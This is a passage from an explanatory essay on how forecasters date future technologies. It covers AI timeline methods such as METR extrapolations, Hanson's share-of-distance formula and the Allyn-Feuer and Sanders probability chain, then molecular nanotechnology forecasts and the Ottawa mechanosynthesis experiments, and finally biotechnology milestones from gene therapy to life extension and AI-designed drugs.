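In November the same group corrected the model itself. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

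They responded by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In those, the median date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff was February 2027. But this discards more than 96% of the model's simulated futures, and the rest depend heavily on a speed-up factor that METR thought could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The group's simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its members said they had reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

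### How much of the distance is behind us?

Robin Hanson's forecast of centuries came from a different kind of calculation, which starts with the share of the distance to human-level AI that researchers have already covered. If progress continues at the same speed, then:

total time = time so far ÷ share covered

Suppose researchers think their subfield has come 10% of the way to human level in the past 20 years. At that rate, getting all the way takes 200 years, and 180 remain. If they say 5%, it takes 400 years, and 380 remain. This method gives a short timeline only when most of the progress has already been made.

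The answer depends on steady progress along a scale that nobody has defined. On a scale where human level is 100, an ability might start at 0.6 points, double every five years and reach about 10 points after 20 years. It would then have covered about a tenth of the distance, so the formula would give 180 more years. But if it kept doubling every five years, it would reach 100 in under 17.

The contrast is more extreme with METR's figures. Three hours is 0.15% of a work-year, and METR's record begins with models from 2019. If the first 0.15% of the distance took seven years, the whole distance would take more than 4,600 years at the same rate, whereas counting doublings from the same three hours gave 38 months. There is good reason to prefer doublings for this measure, since a straight line fits the past data badly. Researchers who estimate their subfield's progress by feel have no such record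 to consult.

The best case for the longer estimate is that experienced researchers may already correct for this. Someone who says "10%" may mean that the field has solved a tenth of the hard problems, including problems that no benchmark measures, and may have good reason to expect the rest to be no easier. Replacing their straight line with a curve would then be a mistake. But we can't tell from the answer "10%" alone whether the researcher meant this.

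Other scales give very different answers. The same straight-line reasoning, applied to the score that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, leads to AGI in early 2029. Hardly anyone would call both this and a wait of centuries reasonable, yet the two calculations differ only in the scale and the recent progress it includes.

Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, doubts that anyone could make a scale of AI's general ability that experts would accept. He had often seen one researcher call a result huge while another called it a minor advance. AI also doesn't improve in the order that people do. It played superhuman chess in 1997, well before it could reliably tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. He points out that even a child's progress would be hard to extrapolate if nobody knew how children grow up. Someone who watched a child from birth to age eight then couldn't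 tell that the child was, say, a third of the way to being able to start a business.

Karnofsky considered other orders in which AI might gain the abilities. It might match the minds of insects, then mice, then monkeys, and show few signs of scientific talent until very near the end. Or it might first do whatever a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. The second idea is similar to the scale METR later built.

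The method needs an interval scale, on which each unit is the same size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this with temperature, where one more degree always means the same increase. AI has no such scale. A test can show that one system is better than another without showing how much better, so nobody can say what 10% of the way means. Lewis's objection also applies to METR's horizons, because an hour is a unit of time rather than ability. Fithian's finding about tasks of 2 to 30 minutes is an example of this problem.

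### Multiplying ten steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of AGI by a fixed year instead of predicting a date. The paper was an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that all had to happen, estimated the chance of each assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and arrived at 0.4%.

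| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| They massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
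| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The definition of "transformative AGI" here is unusually demanding. It means AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than human labor costs, and is already in use on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still expected "stunning advancements" by 2043, and thought transformative AGI was much more likely after that.

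The first five steps account for most of the low estimate, and the cost step lowers it the most. Even if nothing could derail progress, the estimated probability would be only 1.1%. The paper uses the human brain as the best guide to how much computing an AGI needs, probably accurate to within a factor of ten thousand either way. It estimates that hardware at the time was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. That leaves a gap of at least a thousandfold, which could close only if AGI needed far less computing than a brain.

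Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, and each step would need 93% for even odds. Multiplying them is valid if every step is necessary and each probability takes full account of the earlier successes, but critics of such chains doubt that either condition is met.

A step isn't necessary if there is a way around it. An AI that learned surgery no faster than a human student could still work in every hospital, because engineers would only need to train it once and copy it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose generic steps that don't assume any particular algorithm or route. That is true of most of their steps, and their one firm commitment, that AGI by 2043 would run on ordinary transistors, looks safe. But the step that requires AI to learn faster than humans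 may assume a particular route.

Links between the steps can matter even more. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it's hard, each has a 25% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each step on its own has a 60% chance, and multiplying the ten chances gives 0.6%. The correct answer is 30%, because the steps tend to succeed together if AI is easy. The first success is evidence that AI is easy, so the chance of the second step should rise to 80%, and if that succeeds too, the chance of the third should rise to 90%. Someone who can't quite imagine AI being easy will set the later numbers too low.

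Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger and made some adjustments. They assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also argued that some links lower the odds, because governments would be more likely to regulate an AI that was about to take people's jobs, and a rival country facing ruin might start a war. Still, 40% and 16% are low figures for a world in which people have already invented the algorithms, and these two steps alone cut the odds by a factor of 16.

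Much of the reasoning behind the first three steps has become outdated since 2023, though none of the steps is complete. AI now does a week's software work in one task, which largely answers the worry, at least in computing, that it would take years to learn skilled work. The brain is also no longer the best basis for estimating cost. In 2023 AI did little professional work that could be measured, but forecasters can now look up the price of a finished task, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that customers find some tasks worth the price.

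Some of the necessary algorithms don't exist yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Cheap robots that can do most physical work don't exist yet either. The five possible derailments can't be ruled out before 2043, because each concerns the whole period up to then.

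Readers can update the guesses in the chain. Raising the first three steps to 90%, 80% and 60% lifts the result from 0.4% to 4.5%, which is still small because the other seven steps haven't changed. In this method, AGI is close when few uncertain steps are left.

Ord's milestone is easier to reach, because an AI could double the pace of science without cheap robots and while costing more than $25 an hour. Leaving out the robot and cost steps raises the updated result to about 12%. Ord gives better than even odds by 2043, so the easier milestone explains only part of the difference.

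## Nanotechnology: dates that depend on the work done

Forecasters can turn a count of the remaining steps into a date only if people are working on those steps. They can assume this for AI, but molecular manufacturing has had very few researchers for most of its history, so forecasters have to guess how much work people will do as well as how hard the work is.

### What remains to be built

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made nanotechnology famous in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which described tiny "assemblers" that would bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. He later proposed a factory in more technical detail, and Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists its targets. Its machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom, and each would perform more than a million operations a second.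 The factory would build a one-kilogram object in under three hours and could double its own capacity in the same time.

The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* divides the job into four parts. Engineers would have to form chemical bonds by pressing molecules together in exactly the right place (mechanosynthesis), assemble the resulting parts into working machines, and run millions of assembly lines side by side. They would also need software to design and simulate it all. A medical robot about a thousandth of a millimetre across might contain many billions of atoms.

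Living cells show that some of this is possible. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, gives the example of ribosomes, the machines in cells that join amino acids into proteins with atomic precision. But nature has no example of the stiff, fast machines that Drexler wants to run in a vacuum, or of a factory that makes a wide range of products cheaply.

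### Forecasts that came due

In a 1993 prediction archived by Elon University, Drexler said that trends in miniaturisation would lead to devices of molecular size around 2015, with the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket. He extrapolated from the steady shrinking of computer parts and didn't estimate how long it would take to build a molecular factory. Nelson and Shipbaugh were more cautious in *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing* (1995), a study for the research organisation RAND. They thought the field was too immature for a fully credible road map and that much basic research remained to be done.

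The boldest dates came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small group that campaigned for early planning. Treder (2008), in *CRN at Five Years Old*, gives the group's original and revised forecasts for molecular manufacturing.

| Confidence | Forecast in 2003 | Forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Might exist | By 2010 | By 2010 to 2015 |
| Likely (2003) or "more plausibly" (2008) | By 2015 | By 2015 to 2020 |
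| Almost certainly | By 2020 | By 2020 to 2025 |

Treder described the change as a delay of about five years. Since five years had also passed, the factory was about as far away as before. Ted Waitt, a philanthropist who supported a technical road map for the field, had described the same pattern in *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2005), saying that nanotechnology's promise had been "twenty years away for the past twenty years".

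The group's own statements didn't quite agree either. The Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that in August 2003 the group's research director, Chris Phoenix, said there was "very little doubt" that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. "Very little doubt" by 2033 expresses similar confidence to "almost certainly" by 2020, but the dates are 13 years apart.

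In 2010, molecular manufacturing existed mainly in computer simulations. The Nanofactory Collaboration had analysed 65 reaction sequences and nine tools for building diamond and related materials, and laboratory tests had begun in October 2008. By 2015, new simulations had stopped appearing in journals. A participant writes in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that the last of those papers came out in 2011, after which the very few people involved filed patent applications instead. Snodin judged in 2022 that researchers had hardly improved at moving atoms with microscope probes since IBM first did it in 1989.

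The group's last date was 2025. That December, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) reported using mechanical control to remove a single hydrogen atom from a silicon surface.

### How the word arrived without the machine

Meanwhile, other kinds of nanotechnology thrived. In the early 2000s the United States set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. The scientist Adam Marblestone gives his impression of its history in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), though he warns that he is no expert on it. He thinks that molecular manufacturing first inspired the programme, but that public alarm about "nano-bots" pushed it towards safer and more immediate projects, such as new kinds of nanoparticles. The alarm included "grey goo", a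 scenario in which self-copying machines consume the planet. Many scientists also avoided molecular manufacturing because being associated with speculation could have damaged their careers.

The change also had a good scientific reason. Marblestone says that the basic tools for molecular manufacturing did not exist in 2003, while chemists could already make useful materials. MIT Technology Review described a growing number of researchers who expected control over the structure of materials, down to a few atoms, to transform computing and medicine. One of them was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry with a new $33 million research centre. *Moses of the Nanoworld* (MIT Technology Review, March 1999) asked whether the new science would leave Drexler behind.

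"Nanotechnology" came to cover almost any work on things about 1 to 100 nanometres in size. The US federal budget for 2015 included more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards molecular manufacturing. Someone who said in 1995 that nanotechnology was twenty years away could claim in 2015 to have been right by pointing to coatings and powders.

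The broader meaning also makes forecasts hard to compare. In 2006 Mihail Roco, who helped to design the American initiative, expected "molecular nanosystems" after 2015 to 2020. In Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future*, he used the term for networks in which molecules serve as devices, a much more modest goal than a factory that can build almost anything. His forecast therefore doesn't support the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates, though it may appear to. Treder believed that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", and took this as growing agreement with his group. He didn't name the scientists, so readers can't tell whether they were thinking of the same machine.

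### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

A critic in Whole Earth Review (1990) complained that enthusiasts imagined handling atoms like the parts of a model. In 2001, Smalley turned this complaint into two specific objections. The first was that chemistry involves many atoms moving at once, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control a reaction, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit in the space. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, so an atom might bond to the finger holding it and might not let go in the right place.

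Smalley and Drexler argued about this in the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in December 2003 by C&EN, the American chemists' news magazine. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without them by bringing the right reactive parts together. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together in a vacuum would not usually produce the intended reaction.

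Drexler's best evidence was a simulated reaction, described by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. In the simulation, a tool carries carbon to a diamond surface, bonds it there, twists 90 degrees to break one of its own bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other. A designer could therefore deal with stickiness by choosing bonds and movements that make the tool release the carbon before the surface does, but nobody had done this in a laboratory.

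A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy, the committee found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but didn't accept them as a reliable guide to what real factories could do. It said that no one could yet predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and it recommended experiments. The physicist Richard Jones raised further difficulties two years later. Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of these were well-known research challenges, "not showstoppers", but only experiments could settle the disagreement.

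### Eighteen carbon atoms

The experiments came from CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, the company grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the security printer Canadian Bank Note bought in 2017.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally maps a surface with a very sharp tip. The Ottawa researchers reversed this arrangement by standing tall molecules upright on one piece of silicon and moving a flat piece of silicon above them. Each molecule acts as both the microscope's tip and a tool for changing the flat piece.

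Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this arrangement to place carbon atoms in pairs. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the flat silicon, which left two reactive spots. They used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from a molecule that carried a carbon pair. They then turned the voltage off and moved the surfaces together, going 50 picometres further on each attempt, which is less than half the length of the pair. Once the carbon had bonded to the silicon, they pulled the surfaces apart, and the rest of the molecule separated from the carbon. They did this nine times to make an X of 18 carbon atoms.

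They also built upwards a little by adding a second pair to one already in place. Building two four-carbon chains side by side took four operations.

| Operation | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four without an error. For this one reaction, the results are a strong answer to Smalley's objections. The researchers needed only one tool at a time, because the prepared surface helped guide the carbon into place. The tool also released the carbon reliably, even though the bond that had to break was calculated to be about 1% stronger than the competing bond.

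Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* how much depends on such details. On bare silicon, the same kind of tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced one of the tool's germanium atoms with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

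This is still very far from a factory. At a 93% success rate, a run of 100 operations would finish without an error less than once in a thousand tries. A run of a billion operations would have an even chance of finishing without an error only if the failure rate were below one in a billion. Engineers could relax this requirement by finding and repairing mistakes, and Blue and colleagues made a start by using a tool to pick up stray silicon atoms. But Cowie and colleagues worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and they took a new image after each small change of depth, which is far slower than a million operations a second. Their work also covers only mechanosynthesis, the first of the Nanofactory Collaboration's four parts, and uses silicon rather than diamond.

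Drexler prefers a different route, which starts with biological molecules that fold and assemble themselves. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, describe DNA origami, in which long strands of DNA fold into planned shapes. Researchers have made boxes, gears and rotors this way, and one small batch can contain a trillion copies. This solves the problem of producing structures in large numbers, which work on the Ottawa method has barely begun to address.

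DNA is much worse at exact placement. A typical flat piece of DNA has around 200 points where chemists can attach something, spread over 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres. The points are therefore about 6 or 7 nanometres apart, while Drexler's factory needs to position molecules to within 0.1 nanometres. Shvydun and colleagues list size, stability and the scale of production as the remaining barriers. Jones doubts that anyone could use soft machines like these to build the hard ones Drexler wants.

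### Few steps and few people

A simple formula explains how a technology can be a few steps away and still many years off:

years left = work remaining ÷ work done each year

Suppose a molecular factory needs another 10,000 person-years of research. Fifty researchers would take 200 years, and 1,000 researchers would take ten. In practice some experiments have to wait for others, so twenty times the staff would not finish twenty times as fast. Even so, two people who agree on the engineering could give dates more than a century apart because they expect different numbers of researchers to work on it.

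Very little of the money for "nanotechnology" went to Drexler's version. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' focused work at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. The total, less than $4 million in ten years, is roughly one day of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's 2015 budget, though this comparison leaves out other groups that were working on related problems. Snodin adds a commercial reason for the low funding, which is that the early steps lead to few products that anyone could sell.

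The American fusion programme shows how a forecast can openly tie its dates to the work done. The 1976 *Fusion Power Program Plan* from ERDA, the government's energy research agency, gave a range of dates for a demonstration power plant, from 1993 to 2005, depending on funding and progress. Fusion Power Associates describes five schedules in the plan, each with its own level of effort and yearly budget. The reference case aimed for 1998, and the total cost was roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

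Fusion research suffered major cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, and the country built none of the large new test facilities that were supposed to come next. 1998 passed without a fusion plant, but we can't conclude much from that about whether the reference case was right, because the plan didn't get the money it called for. Even with full funding, the physics might have caused delays.

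Molecular manufacturing had no public plan like this when the early forecasts were made. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* proposes a complete development programme, but it is dated "2008/2025", and the Nanofactory Collaboration gives 2025 as the year of publication. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's dates, as Treder quotes them, come with no budget. Phoenix expected the technology's "immense utility" to speed up its development, so part of his forecast was that people would do the work, and that part was wrong.

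By 2015 Phoenix had made his forecast conditional. He and Drexler told Open Philanthropy that molecular manufacturing powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade if there was substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The three other experts Open Philanthropy consulted thought it was further away. The decade ended in 2025 with neither condition met, so the forecast remains untested, as does the fusion plan's 1998 date.

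Jones acknowledges the funding problems but thinks progress has been slow mainly because the science is difficult. The Ottawa project gives him some support. Wang, an early investor in the company behind it, says in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the work took about fifteen years and received a $40 million agreement with the Canadian government. If it takes that long to place carbon pairs reliably, a whole factory within a decade is hard to believe, even with much more money. But the project also shows that effort matters, because it produced the results that were missing in 2010 and 2020.

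The few people working on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped publishing in 2011, and hardly anyone outside the field seems to have noticed. That is a reason for forecasters to be less confident that they would notice a secret project. Snodin thought outsiders would probably notice a large one, for instance because the relevant academics had stopped publishing. Snodin did know about the Canadian project but didn't think its approach was the most promising.

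### Why forecasts that assume AI are shorter

In one online discussion, someone predicted "planet-killing nanotechnology" within twenty years. A reader who doubted this expected self-copying machines to take "several decades at the low end", and perhaps over a century, unless there was an AI singularity, in which AI causes a runaway acceleration of technology. That forecast depends on whether people or AI do the work. Another reader pointed out that bacteria were already tiny self-copying machines, though this depends on what counts as a machine.

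Snodin gives a 1% to 2% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. He defines advanced nanotechnology as technology at least roughly equal to a factory that makes many high-performance products for $1,000 a kilogram or less and can produce its own weight in goods in three days. He defines transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

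Snodin's low figure partly reflects past progress. He guesses that researchers came perhaps 10% of the way to molecular manufacturing in 35 years. The straight-line method that gave Hanson centuries for AI would put the remaining wait at 315 years. In 2013, Hanson guessed that something like advanced nanotechnology was 100 to 300 years away. Snodin's median is earlier, around 2110, but it is conditional on the technology being possible at all, and he puts the chance of that between 20% and 70%.

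For the route through AI, he multiplies three guesses:

16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (the technology is possible) × 40% (AI leads to it before 2040) = about 3%

Adding the 1% to 2% probability without AI gives a total of 4% to 5%. So even in 2022, when Snodin thought transformative AI by 2040 was unlikely, most of his probability for advanced nanotechnology by 2040 came from AI. He calls all these numbers "very made up" and invites readers to substitute their own.

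The first guess is the easiest to update. Ord's forecast gives slightly better than even odds of a similar event, AI that doubles the pace of science, by 2040. Replacing 16% with 50% raises the probability of the AI route from 3% to 10%, even if the forecaster's view of the chemistry stays the same. A forecaster who was certain of such AI would get 20%, or more if it came early and had longer to work. But the result can't exceed 50%, because AI can't build something physically impossible.

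Forecasts that molecular manufacturing will arrive soon often assume that advanced AI will arrive first and help develop it. If someone predicts transformative AI by 2030 and molecular factories by 2035, the second date is not independent evidence that the world will change quickly, and a forecaster who revises the first date will probably revise the second too.

Advanced AI would shorten the wait mainly by doing the research that too few people do now. It could design tools like the ones in Ottawa, simulate their reactions and choose the next experiment. Snodin notes that AI had already improved the modelling of proteins, which matters for the biological route. The experiments would still take time, because a person or machine would have to make the molecules, cool the microscope and find out which bond breaks.

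## Biotechnology: from first demonstration to ordinary use

A medicine that works in the laboratory still needs years of tests in people, so a biotechnology has several arrival dates. Researchers get a result in cells or animals, doctors treat a first patient, a regulator approves the treatment, and eventually ordinary hospitals offer it. Decades can pass between the laboratory result and ordinary use, and someone who says a cure is close could mean any of these dates.

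### When was gene therapy close?

Gene therapy gives a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty or missing gene, usually carried by a modified virus. The early dates in the table come from *Gene Therapy for Bone Engineering* and *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy*, and the later ones from *Gene therapy in ophthalmology* and *Gene therapy of rare diseases as a milestone in medicine*.

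| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1966 | Edward Tatum suggests using viruses to carry genes into patients' cells |
| 1974 | Doctors give two patients a natural virus that they believe carries the missing gene, with no effect |
| 1990 | The first approved trial meant to treat patients begins, for a severe immune deficiency |
| 1999 | Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, dies after receiving a gene therapy in a trial |
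| Early 2000s | Five of 20 patients treated for another immune deficiency develop leukaemia |
| 2012 | European regulators approve their first gene therapy, Glybera, for a very rare metabolic disorder |

The 1990 trial was a demonstration more than a cure. Doctors took white blood cells from two girls, added the missing gene and put the cells back. One girl improved moderately and the other did not, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*. *Progresses towards safe and efficient gene therapy vectors* adds that the four-year-old whose treatment was hailed as a success still had to take the usual medication for her disease.

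*Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* recounts that when trials began in the late 1980s, people predicted gene therapy would become a treatment for single-gene diseases in less than a decade. The first patient was treated within a year or two, sooner than predicted, but Europe did not approve a gene therapy that doctors could prescribe until more than twenty years later.

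Enthusiasm for gene therapy was a poor guide to when it would be approved. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, so if "close" means within ten years, approval became close in 2002. But *Current and Future Prospects for Gene Therapy for Rare Genetic Diseases* describes the 1990s as the decade of great optimism, which ended when Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases temporarily halted trials. Few people would have called gene therapy close at that time.

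Glybera's approval in 2012 didn't lead to wide use either, because so few people have the disorder it treats. Doctors can now offer a growing number of safe and effective gene therapies to patients with certain rare diseases, but the prediction from the 1980s still hasn't come true for most people with a single-gene disease.

### An AIDS vaccine in "about two years"

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. In her written statement, which McGinnis (1984) circulated to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years".

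The promise grew as other people repeated it. *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government background paper of the same date, turned the hope into an expectation that a vaccine "should be ready for clinical testing" within two years. AP also reported when a vaccine would be ready for testing, but gave the time as two or three years. NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* said instead that the vaccine "might be developed within two years", and the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words* describes a hope that it could be *produced* in that time. A vaccine ready for testing has reached only the first-patient stage, and it may well fail there. But someone who heard that it would be developed by 1986 could reasonably have expected to receive it soon afterwards.

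Heckler later admitted that even the original forecast was wrong. In an account reproduced by National History Day, she says Robert Gallo, whose laboratory had identified the virus, told her a vaccine would take two years. This "turned out to be totally incorrect", because nobody yet knew how much trouble the virus's way of replicating would cause.

The optimism had some basis. Gallo's laboratory had found a way to mass-produce the virus, and Heckler cited that process as the reason to expect a vaccine. The scientists had completed a known step, but their forecast left out a harder one that they hadn't discovered. The science journalist Judith Randal expressed doubts at the time in MIT Technology Review. More than forty years later, there is still no approved vaccine.

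### Thousand-year lives, or no change this century

Forecasts for radical life extension are even further apart. The optimists' milestone is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. The theorist Aubrey de Grey coined the phrase in 2004, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

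The arithmetic shows why its supporters jump from modest gains to enormous lifespans. If the yearly gain stays constant, then:

years still to live = present life expectancy ÷ (1 − years gained per year)

24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026) ("Futurist Says Life Expectancy Will Soon Grow Faster Than We Age") reports futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that research already adds about four months of life expectancy for each year lived. At that rate, someone who expects 30 more years would get 45. A gain of 11 months a year would give them 360 years, and with a gain of 12 months, only accidents and similar causes would limit their lifespan.

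De Grey makes a similar argument in Edge's *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*. He expects the first human therapies to add only 30 to 50 years of life, but those years would give researchers time to improve the therapies. He therefore expects many people alive today to reach 1,000.

In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, de Grey says that "Nobody has the faintest idea how long it's going to take," then gives a 50% chance of escape velocity in 20 to 25 years. SENS Research Foundation's *Defeating Aging by 2036* reports a later estimate of a 50% chance that ageing could be under medical control in as little as 15 years.

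Kurzweil's dates usually appear without odds, and they vary. He gives 2030 in his 2024 book, according to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), and "roughly 2032" in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. The November 2026 report in 24 Канал gives the date as 2029.

S. Jay Olshansky, who has studied life expectancy for decades, reached a very different conclusion with colleagues in 2024. They found that life expectancy rose more slowly after 1990 in countries where people live longest. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) notes that the maximum lifespan did not change between 1990 and 2019. Olshansky's group expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100. According to sportärztezeitung's summary, they judge radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine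 can markedly slow the biological processes of ageing.

De Grey expects researchers to meet that condition. He could accept every figure in the paper and keep his forecast, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 reveal little about drugs that nobody had invented yet. The figures are stronger evidence against Kurzweil, who describes a gain that is already large and growing. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 he and his colleagues had correctly predicted the slowdown.

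The last century's rise in life expectancy is weak evidence that it will double again. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". But he concedes that much of the rise came from preventing early deaths, mostly of children. Suppose 40% of people die in infancy and everyone else dies at 67, which gives an average of about 40. Saving all the infants raises the average to 67 without any adult living longer. That gain can happen only once, so reaching an average of 150 would require adults to age more slowly.

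### Why ageing is slow to test

If a drug let people live to 150, researchers who gave it to 50-year-olds would have to wait a century to see the full effect, but they could measure a drop in death rates much sooner. Suppose 2% of people around the age of 70 die each year, and a drug cuts that rate by a fifth. By a standard statistical formula, a trial would need about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means following about 7,000 people for five years. Because adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, cutting them by a fifth would add about two and a half years of life.

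A large, expensive trial could therefore show a modest benefit within a decade, but it would not show whether anyone can reach 150. Even data on modest benefits are scarce. Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* warns that, at the present pace, another few decades could pass without good data on how the early therapies affect human lifespan.

A reliable substitute for measuring lifespan would make testing far quicker. The main candidates are ageing clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as chemical tags on DNA or proteins in the blood. But a measure that tracks ageing well in untreated people can still mislead researchers about a treatment, because a drug might change the proteins that a clock uses without changing how long people live.

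Amodei guesses that the most important missing tool is a marker that stays accurate even when people design drugs to improve its readings. To prove this, researchers would have to compare the marker with actual lifespans under several treatments, so they need some slow trials before they can skip the rest. They can first test a marker in mice, which live only two or three years, but one that works in mice may not work in people.

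### The part that AI speeds up

In the same essay, Amodei predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists, the same "country of geniuses" that he hoped for by 2026 or 2027. They would end between 2032 and 2037 if it arrived in 2027, but between 2043 and 2048 if it arrived in 2038, even if Amodei's view of biology stayed the same.

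Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Many of these discoveries are tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a lack of skill and imagination often delays such discoveries, and that millions of brilliant AI researchers could make them ten times as fast. He doesn't predict a larger speedup because cells and animals grow at their own speed and some discoveries have to wait for others.

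Asked in a 2025 television interview whether AI could end all disease, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so", as Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes him. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* gives his reason: designing a drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

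Rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (progressive scarring of the lungs), shows how much of the ten years is spent on design. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. AJMC reports that the company had a drug candidate after 18 months and finished the first safety tests in people after 30. The remaining dates come from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The table counts from the end of 2019, when the company identified the protein.

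| Stage | Ends (actual or planned) | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the protein and design the drug | Mid-2021 | 18 |
| First safety tests in people | Mid-2022 | 12 |
| Phase 2 trial and preparation for Phase 3 | September 2026 | 51 |
| Recruit the Phase 3 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patients for a year and analyse the results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
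| Regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

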